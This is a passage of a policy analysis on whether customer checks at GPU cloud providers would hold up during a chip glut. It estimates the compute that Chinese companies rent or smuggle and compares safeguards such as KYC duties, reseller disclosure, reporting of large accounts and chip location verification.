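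**Visibility.** A wrong name on a cloud account makes it harder to find out who is developing which AI systems, even if the user breaks no rule. After a cyberattack by an AI system, for example, investigators might trace the system to a cloud account registered to a company with no staff. The provider could still tell them how many chips the account used and when, but the investigators would have to identify the user some other way.

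Intelligence agencies could also lose information if customers can hide who they are. Tan notes that US law lets agencies collect information from American clouds about foreigners outside the country, which may give them a view of Chinese AI development. If a Chinese developer rents through a company registered in Delaware, an agency may not realise that the real customer is foreign. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in other countries because of this collection, so agencies may already be missing much of this information.

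Weaker checks would weaken the power to cut companies off from compute. A provider can shut down an account in minutes, but it can obey an order to stop serving a company only if it knows which accounts belong to that company. When the US Treasury adds a company to a sanctions list, a provider searches its records for the name. If the company rents through a subsidiary that the provider hasn't linked to it, the search finds nothing and the service continues.

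An order based on behaviour can still work, because a provider that sees an account attacking other networks can close it without knowing who is behind it. But the customer can then open another account. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that hackers already set up accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate, and that layers of resellers protect them further. Switching accounts is harder for someone training a large model, who has to find another big cluster each time. Even so, the customer usually keeps copies of the unfinished model, so it loses weeks rather than the whole project. Closing the account can't recover a model that is already finished.

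A provider that can't see which of a reseller's clients is causing a problem has to either trust the reseller to remove that client or cut off all of the reseller's clients.

Weaker checks would have little effect on oversight of the best-known developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud partners know who their customers are, and would still know during a glut of GPUs. The checks matter most for developers that are unknown or want to stay unknown.

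### Is one careless provider enough?

A careless GPU cloud can do only as much computing as its chips allow, whereas one office of Danske Bank could handle billions of euros for suspicious customers and a single careless DNA company could supply a dangerous virus. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The 757 H100s that a data center may rent to Chinese companies without a licence would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. In a year, their total would be just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

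| H100s | Operations in 90 days | Operations in a year | What this is enough for |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Passes the EU's 10^23 mark in a month |
| 757 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | A model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months |
| 3,250 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | Reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 90 days |
| 32,500 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | Reaches the Californian threshold in 90 days |
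| 162,000 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | A model like Grok 4 in 90 days |

Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It would take 757 H100s more than fifty years to perform that many. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, although developers rarely publish the figures. Developers also run experiments and restart failed attempts, which widens the gap. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project can use two to four times as much computing as the final run.

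A small provider can't serve anyone who wants to train a frontier model from scratch. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that renters with small allocations may be unable to run large training jobs, which limits the size of their models and how fast they can improve them.

But 757 H100s are enough for a lot of other work. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model behind R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $7.6 million, an attractive order for a small neocloud with idle chips. V3 dates from December 2024 and is now far from the frontier. A developer could more easily adapt a newer, freely released model, which usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original.

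Under EU guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, which is more than 757 H100s perform in 90 days. A customer of a small cloud could therefore change a powerful model considerably without EU regulators treating it as the model's developer.

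Running a model takes even less compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a rough conversion of 0.8 million tokens (word fragments) per H100 per hour. At that rate, 757 H100s could produce about 14.5 billion tokens a day, enough for 1.4 million people to use 10,000 each. Someone could also use the same chips to run a large automated fraud or hacking operation. One careless provider, even a small one, is probably enough for these purposes.

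**Careless providers can also be large.** The legal limit of 757 chips applies only to customers the provider knows are Chinese. A provider that hasn't asked where a customer is from might rent 5,000 chips to a company it believes is Singaporean. SemiAnalysis left 125 small providers unreviewed and put their combined market share at about 5 percent. If around 9 million H100s' worth of chips are available to rent worldwide, those providers average about 3,600 each. Most of them probably have fewer and a handful have many more, but a typical provider among the larger ones could supply over 10^25 operations in a few months if it rented all its chips to one customer.

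A young provider can also grow quickly. Aolani owned only about $100 million of hardware when it planned a cluster of 36,000 B200s for ByteDance. Running at 40 percent of their peak, those chips would have performed roughly 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about half of what it took to train Grok 4. The plan shows that a company doesn't have to be a hyperscaler to support a very large training run, though ByteDance wasn't a hidden customer.

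It is hard to build a cluster of that size without a supplier or lender noticing, but a careless provider with 500 chips attracts very little attention. The providers most likely to go unnoticed are therefore the least useful to a frontier developer.

**Could a developer combine several small providers?** Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take 43 providers with 757 H100s each, and the slow connections between them would slow training. Developers have trained models across separate sites, but the published examples are much smaller than frontier models. Some newer training methods, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to split. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and distant sites can produce these attempts separately.

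Banks have long dealt with this kind of splitting. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their deposits. Egan and Heim expected this to be less of a problem in computing, because most customers would use either far less or far more than the threshold they had in mind. That was plausible for a threshold at the scale of GPT-4, but the limit in the November 2026 rule is about the size of a well-funded startup's cluster. Many honest customers probably rent close to that amount, so a customer that had split a larger order wouldn't stand out.

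These calculations will become outdated. If training keeps becoming more efficient, a given number of operations will produce a more capable model each year, so small, careless providers will matter more.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies already rent?

The best public estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and all predate the November 2026 rule. They are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

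| What it measures | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chips rented by Chinese companies | Probably about 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million | King |
| Chips rented by Chinese companies | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |

The widest range comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. For the upper end, King started with Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which left 16 million, and then what the clouds had set aside for leading American developers, which left 11 million. Sorting through the smaller owners brought the total down to 9 million. That is the most Chinese companies could rent, and the true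 number would be that high only if they rented nearly all of it. The lower end adds up the deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

Even the starting data are rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated its total by around 1 million H100-equivalents. That error was as large as some estimates of all the compute Chinese companies rent.

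ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain numbers many thousands of times and looks at the spread of the totals. The inputs were the likely sizes of known clusters, especially one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, plus a guess at the size of deals nobody has discovered. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American clouds what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer. It considers the neoclouds the least understood part of the market. The author had heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for chips, but didn't know how many neoclouds had agreed.

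By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips made up 36 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies, well above the Institute for Progress estimate of 23 percent. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from what China's AI models would need and also reached about 2.8 million. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because ChinaTalk based some of the second article's inputs on a general impression of how well companies were doing.

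Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers, but the connections that matter most in training are between chips in the same cluster.

Smuggling is a separate channel, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated in two ways. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or reporters said had gone missing or been diverted. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised that to about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The 660,000 in the table is a weighted blend of the two simulations.

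The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that the public hears about roughly a quarter of it, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the missing H100-equivalents, because Nvidia found only about 86,000 of the company's 136,000 imported chips at Megaspeed's sites. If the rest were running in another data center, they belong in the estimate of rented chips instead.

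Before the November 2026 rule, most of the known rentals were legal and made to customers the provider knew, so these totals don't measure how much weak checks had let through. They would also be a poor way to notice if checks got worse, because a hundred careless providers renting 757 H100s each to hidden Chinese customers would add about 76,000, while the range in ChinaTalk's estimate alone is 1.2 million wide.

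## Which safeguards would still work in a glut?

In a glut, safeguards work best if the provider loses something by not knowing who its customers are, or if someone else checks them. A safeguard that depends on the provider wanting to know will probably fail. Governments have hardly tried any of these safeguards on GPU clouds, and most judgements about them are based on other industries or on guesswork.

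### A legal duty to ask

Technology policy researcher Asad Ramzanali proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) regime in "Why the Cloud Needs Competition", a magazine article from early 2026. It would require clouds to verify who uses their infrastructure and report those users' identities to federal authorities. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, backed the idea in a reply in Issues in Science and Technology. The fellow thinks clouds probably already know something about their biggest customers, but considers this "informal awareness" a poor substitute for verified records.

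Under a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, a missing ownership document would be a violation even if the customer turned out to be harmless. An inspector could find the gap in an afternoon without proving what a manager knew. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2023 that controls on cloud services would probably be ineffective without a KYC duty, because a provider would be liable only if officials later discovered that it had known about a Chinese user.

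The penalty would have to be large, though. The idle provider in the earlier example gains $14.4 million from one doubtful customer. If inspectors visited one provider in ten each year, only a fine above $144 million would outweigh that gain. It may be more practical to require the automatic cut-off that Heim and Egan proposed for accounts that exceed a threshold without a full check. Inspectors can test for such a system more easily than they can reinvestigate a provider's customers.

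A reluctant provider could also comply only formally, by filing a customer's certificate of incorporation and asking nothing more. New York's garages ran the required emissions test and still passed some cars that should have failed. A law that lists the necessary documents makes this harder than one that requires "robust" diligence, but a front company can also use the list to prepare.

The fellow doesn't say in the reply how large a customer should be before the duty applies. Tan would start with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audit other renters once they exceed a computing threshold. If a full check costs $5,000, which is a guess, then at the October H100 price it would equal about a third of a month's rent for eight chips, 2.5 percent for 100 chips and 0.3 percent for 757. A threshold of around 72,000 chip-hours a year, or 100 chips for a month, would exempt most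 small accounts. Counting chip-hours would also cover a customer who rents a moderate number of chips for a long time.

The reply uses Shenzhen University's purchase of AWS time as an example of the gap that KYC would close. But that order was tiny and went through a reseller. A KYC requirement with a sensible threshold would not have covered it, and one without a threshold might have led AWS to check only the reseller.

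### Naming a reseller's customers

Under the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, a foreign reseller could still have kept its customers' names to itself. A stricter rule would require the reseller to identify each large end user to the data center's operator. The operator could then compare the name with its sign-in records and cut off one client without cutting off the rest.

Resellers can fairly object to giving an operator their clients' names, since the operator could then approach those clients directly and offer a lower price. In a glut, the operator would be very tempted to do so. The reseller could instead give the names to an outside compliance firm, or clients could open their own accounts with the cloud, as in one mode of dstack.

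Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to continue in a glut. A reseller that offers to rent 500 idle chips can refuse to name the end users and go to another operator if pressed. BIS could change the operator's incentive by counting chips with unnamed end users as if Chinese companies were using them. Without a licence, a Malaysian data center could then rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies and unnamed clients combined, so each chip rented to an unnamed client would leave one fewer for known Chinese customers.

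There is no public sign that BIS is considering this, but its rule is still open for comment. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and how operators add up chips as issues the industry should comment on. Companies will presumably argue for a looser count. Even a strict count wouldn't catch a reseller that names a convincing front company.

### A checker the provider doesn't choose

Avellar and Grunewald would use outside auditors for some checks on chip buyers. A GPU cloud with idle chips would have a strong incentive to pick a lenient auditor if it could choose its own. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported far more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them.

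In a similar scheme for GPU clouds, the government could license several checking firms, assign one at random to each large new customer, and pay it from a levy on chip rental. A neocloud that rents out 2,000 H100s for 70 percent of the year earns about $34 million at the October price. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise $34,000, enough for six or seven checks at the guessed price. The neocloud would pay the same whether or not the checker approved its customers, and it couldn't save money by skipping a check.

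Speed is the main practical problem. A two-week wait would cost a provider with 1,024 idle chips about $700,000 in lost rent at $2 per chip per hour, and the customer might not wait. A certificate that every provider accepts for a year would help, since most customers would then arrive already checked. A shared register of certificates could also reveal a customer who rents 700 chips from each of several providers. But a front company that was given a certificate by mistake could use it at every provider.

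A checker also sees only the customers that the provider discloses. To find undisclosed ones, it needs information from another source, such as the building's electricity bill. If a data center uses enough power for 3,000 busy chips while its listed customers rent 2,000, the checker should ask about the other 1,000.

### Reports of large accounts

ChinaTalk wants clouds to report their Chinese customers, and wants the government to be able to make Nvidia disclose who uses the chips at foreign neoclouds in Southeast Asia. Nvidia may already have much of this information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Getting these lists from one American company would be much easier than collecting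 them from 200 providers in dozens of countries. But a neocloud that already has too many chips has little reason to keep its list up to date.

A reporting duty can work even if a provider has little interest in who its customers are, as long as it requires facts instead of suspicions. The provider would report the name on the contract, the source of payment and the number of chips and hours, all of which it needs for billing. Officials would decide what looked suspicious. They could also combine reports from several providers, which no single provider can do.

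The provider might report the name of a shell company, and officials would then have to find out who was behind it. But a month-old company that rents 2,000 chips would stand out in a list of large accounts. A false report would also be easier to prosecute than a failure to ask about the customer.

A small government team could sort through reports of large chip rentals, though investigating even 1 percent of the customers named would take a lot of work. Financial firms in the United States file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up, but large chip rentals are much rarer. If about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide, at most 12,000 customers could each be renting 757 at once. The real number is probably far smaller, because the largest developers rent many more than that.

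ChinaTalk also argues against exposing clouds to excessive liability. A law could protect a provider that reported accurately on a customer that later turned out to be a front. This would give a provider with idle GPUs a reason to report, but some providers might then treat a filed report as permission to serve anyone.

### Making sellers and lenders share the loss

After the November 2026 rule, some sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly told neoclouds they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC). This condition is stricter than both the law and the 49 percent cap that Nvidia had reportedly set earlier that month. So fear of liability can change sellers' behaviour within days, but it may lead to blanket refusals instead of better checks, as it did among banks.

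In a glut, neoclouds would fear this threat less, and sellers would be less willing to make it. Legal liability would help with the sellers' reluctance, because a sale to a careless neocloud could then cost the seller more than it earned. Liability would do little about chips that are already installed, except where the neocloud still depends on the seller for repairs and software.

Liability for lenders is harder to design. In 1990 a US appeals court held that a lender could be liable for a bankrupt borrower's pollution if it was involved enough in the borrower's finances to be able to influence how the company handled waste. Lenders complained that this discouraged them from monitoring borrowers, and Congress narrowed the liability in 1996. A law that punished banks for what they knew about a neocloud's customers could also discourage them from asking about those customers.

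It would be better to require banks to obtain a neocloud's current customer list at set points, such as when they pay out a loan, refinance it or forgive a missed payment. Missed payments are common in a glut, and a neocloud that needs more time to pay can hardly refuse. The requirement would make borrowing somewhat more expensive, and a struggling neocloud might turn to a lender in a country without it. But Asian banks already ask for much of this information before they lend more, so the extra cost may be small.

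### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Department of Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The act is close to becoming law but isn't law yet. One of the other two bills targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.

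*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the draft allowed three methods: companies could attest to where their chips are, inspectors could visit, or the chips could respond to location signals. Attestation depends on the provider's honesty, so it would be a poor choice in a glut. Inspections depend on having enough inspectors.

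With location signals, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary fibre, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

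Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It can't distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, but it can easily distinguish either from one in Shenzhen.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement them. Foster said they never put this in writing.

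On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the records feed into BIS audits and the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Megaspeed alone imported more than that, so coverage is still far from complete. Nvidia says the tool is part of a wider programme to strengthen oversight of how customers deploy and access its technology. It hasn't said when the requirement will start.

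Location checks could be especially useful in a glut, because bankrupt or struggling neoclouds sell chips, and second-hand chips are easy to lose track of. But a chip that stops responding to the checks would be a weaker warning sign than usual, since a provider may switch off idle racks to save electricity. BIS could require providers to turn on each chip for a few minutes every month.

These checks can't show who is using a chip. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta and Tencent's in Japan would have passed every test, because they were where they were supposed to be.

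### The case against cloud controls

Small providers would bear the highest cost relative to their income. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that Nvidia's tool is free but that the new requirements also affect its smaller partners, such as an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. *AI Export Controls*, from the think tank American Action Forum, argues that new remote-access laws would probably limit AI innovation in the United States. A high threshold and reusable certificates would reduce these costs, but in a glut even a modest cost could put a weak provider out of business.

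Critics may also see KYC as government surveillance of private computing. The Center for a New American Security fellow replies that clouds would report who their customers are, not what they store or run, and that banks already do something similar. This answers the main worry, but a list of large accounts could still reveal to competitors that a startup is about to train a big model. The law should limit who can see the list and how long the government keeps it.

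Tan warns that controls would cost host countries revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory. Governments are more likely to object if their data centers are empty. Letting a host country's own regulator run the checks and share the results might help, if the regulator has the staff and wants to cooperate.

China could also retaliate, and better customer checks can't remove that risk. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, partly because the United States had extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies and partly in response to US tariffs. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs.

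If checks are a nuisance, foreign data centers may also switch to Chinese chips, though Tan concedes that Chinese manufacturers currently have few to export. A glut of cheap American chips would make switching even less attractive to most customers, but low prices wouldn't matter to a Chinese developer that can't rent those chips. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may instead train their models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. They could run the models on many small clusters, which are harder to monitor than one large one.

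In 2023 CSET worried that the US could restrict cloud services only when Americans were involved in the sale. That would have burdened American companies and encouraged foreign ones to take Americans off their China sales teams. The November 2026 rule largely removes this worry because it applies to the chips, so companies can't avoid it by changing their sales teams.

Tan leaves open how valuable the intelligence is that American agencies get from Chinese customers of American clouds. A ban would cut off this intelligence, while a reporting requirement would add to it as long as the customers stayed. But the more strictly the government acts on the reports, the more reason those customers have to leave or hide.

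BIS also struggles to enforce the controls on hardware. Tan recommended that BIS examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models, but the November 2026 rule applies to far smaller clusters. BIS therefore has many more applications to examine than it would under Tan's proposal, and it may have to decide them either slowly or carelessly.

Tan also argued in May that the United States could use cloud controls as leverage only once, so it shouldn't use them too early. The November rule has already used much of that leverage. The remaining questions are mostly about how to enforce the rule.

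### When a rule creates idle chips

A rule that removes customers also leaves some capacity idle, and idle capacity makes providers careless. Tan reports that much of the capacity in Southeast Asia was due to serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. The November 2026 rule gave existing services 90 days to get a licence, and shipments already on their way have until 21 December to arrive. The neocloud from the earlier loan example would owe its lenders about $6 million over those 90 days.

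Giving providers more time would help them find other customers, but it would also give restricted developers more computing time. BIS could limit this by letting a provider that has applied for a licence and named its customers continue, with fewer chips each month, until BIS decides. Providers that had not named their customers would have to stop at the original deadline.

A strict rule is easier to introduce when chips are scarce, because providers that lose customers to it can find new ones. That scarcity may be ending. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, argues that the China curbs are freeing up chips just as a lot of other capacity comes up for rent. SpaceX has reportedly cut its rent for Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent, and Anthropic has handed back some chips. This is an early sign from one newsletter, but Asian providers looking for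 American customers could soon face much more competition.

Governments could also rent stranded chips for public research. In the earlier example, a doubtful customer paying $2.00 per chip-hour was worth $14.4 million a year to an idle provider. If a government offered $1.00, the doubtful customer would be worth $9 million a year more than the government's offer, and the break-even chance of detection would fall from 14 to 9 percent. Renting 1,024 chips would cost taxpayers about $9 million a year, so it makes sense only if researchers need them. The rentals could also reward companies that bet on a legal gap staying open.

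Helping providers find customers who have already passed a check would be much cheaper. A government that wants to pay for more than that could demand full customer records from providers in return.

### When a provider fails

If a neocloud goes bankrupt, a buyer may take over its customer contracts along with its chips. The contracts are often worth the most because they bring in money immediately. The old owner, its lenders and the new owner would all lose money if someone discovered that the largest customer was a front company. The new owner may also inherit customer files that the understaffed provider had stopped updating months earlier.

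When a large customer's contract is sold to another provider, regulators could require the buyer to check that customer again as if it were new, within perhaps 60 days. The same duty should apply to a bank that seizes the chips and keeps renting them out. A custodian also needs to keep a failed provider's billing and sign-in records, so that it's still possible to find out who used its chips after the company is gone.

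US officials already have some leverage over buyers. In 2002 the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich agreed to pay $1.76 million over illegal exports that a business had begun before Sigma-Aldrich bought its assets. If buyers fear penalties for a seller's violations, they may take only the chips and not the customer contracts, and honest customers would lose service on short notice. A Department of Justice policy can help. Buyers can generally expect not to be prosecuted for crimes they discover at an acquired company if they report them within six months of the purchase, cooperate and fix the problem. BIS could offer similar protection to buyers that recheck customers on time.

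Repeated customer checks would lower the price of some contracts, and lenders would recover less, but a contract that might be illegal should be worth less.

The ratings below are judgements, since no government has tested these safeguards on GPU clouds in a glut.

| Safeguard | Provider that doesn't want to check | Provider outside the United States | Hidden end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal KYC duty above a threshold | Partly works; the provider may only collect paperwork | Works if the duty comes with US chips or the host country adopts it | Weak against a good front company |
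| Resellers name end users to the operator | Weak, unless unnamed users count towards a limit | Could work through the November 2026 rule | Works if the reseller is honest |
| Outside checker assigned by the government | Strong, if the checker can also measure total use | Needs the host country's consent | Probably the best chance, but some owners will stay hidden |
| Reports of large accounts | Fairly strong, since the provider reports only billing facts | Possible through Nvidia's customer lists | Can reveal a suspicious account but not who is behind it |
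| Liability for chip sellers | Strong before the sale, weak afterwards | Works while the provider needs US chips | Weak |
| Customer lists for lenders | Strong when the provider needs money | Depends on where the lender is | Helps only if the lender investigates the names |
| Chip location checks | Strong with signals, weak with attestations | Strong for US chips | No help |
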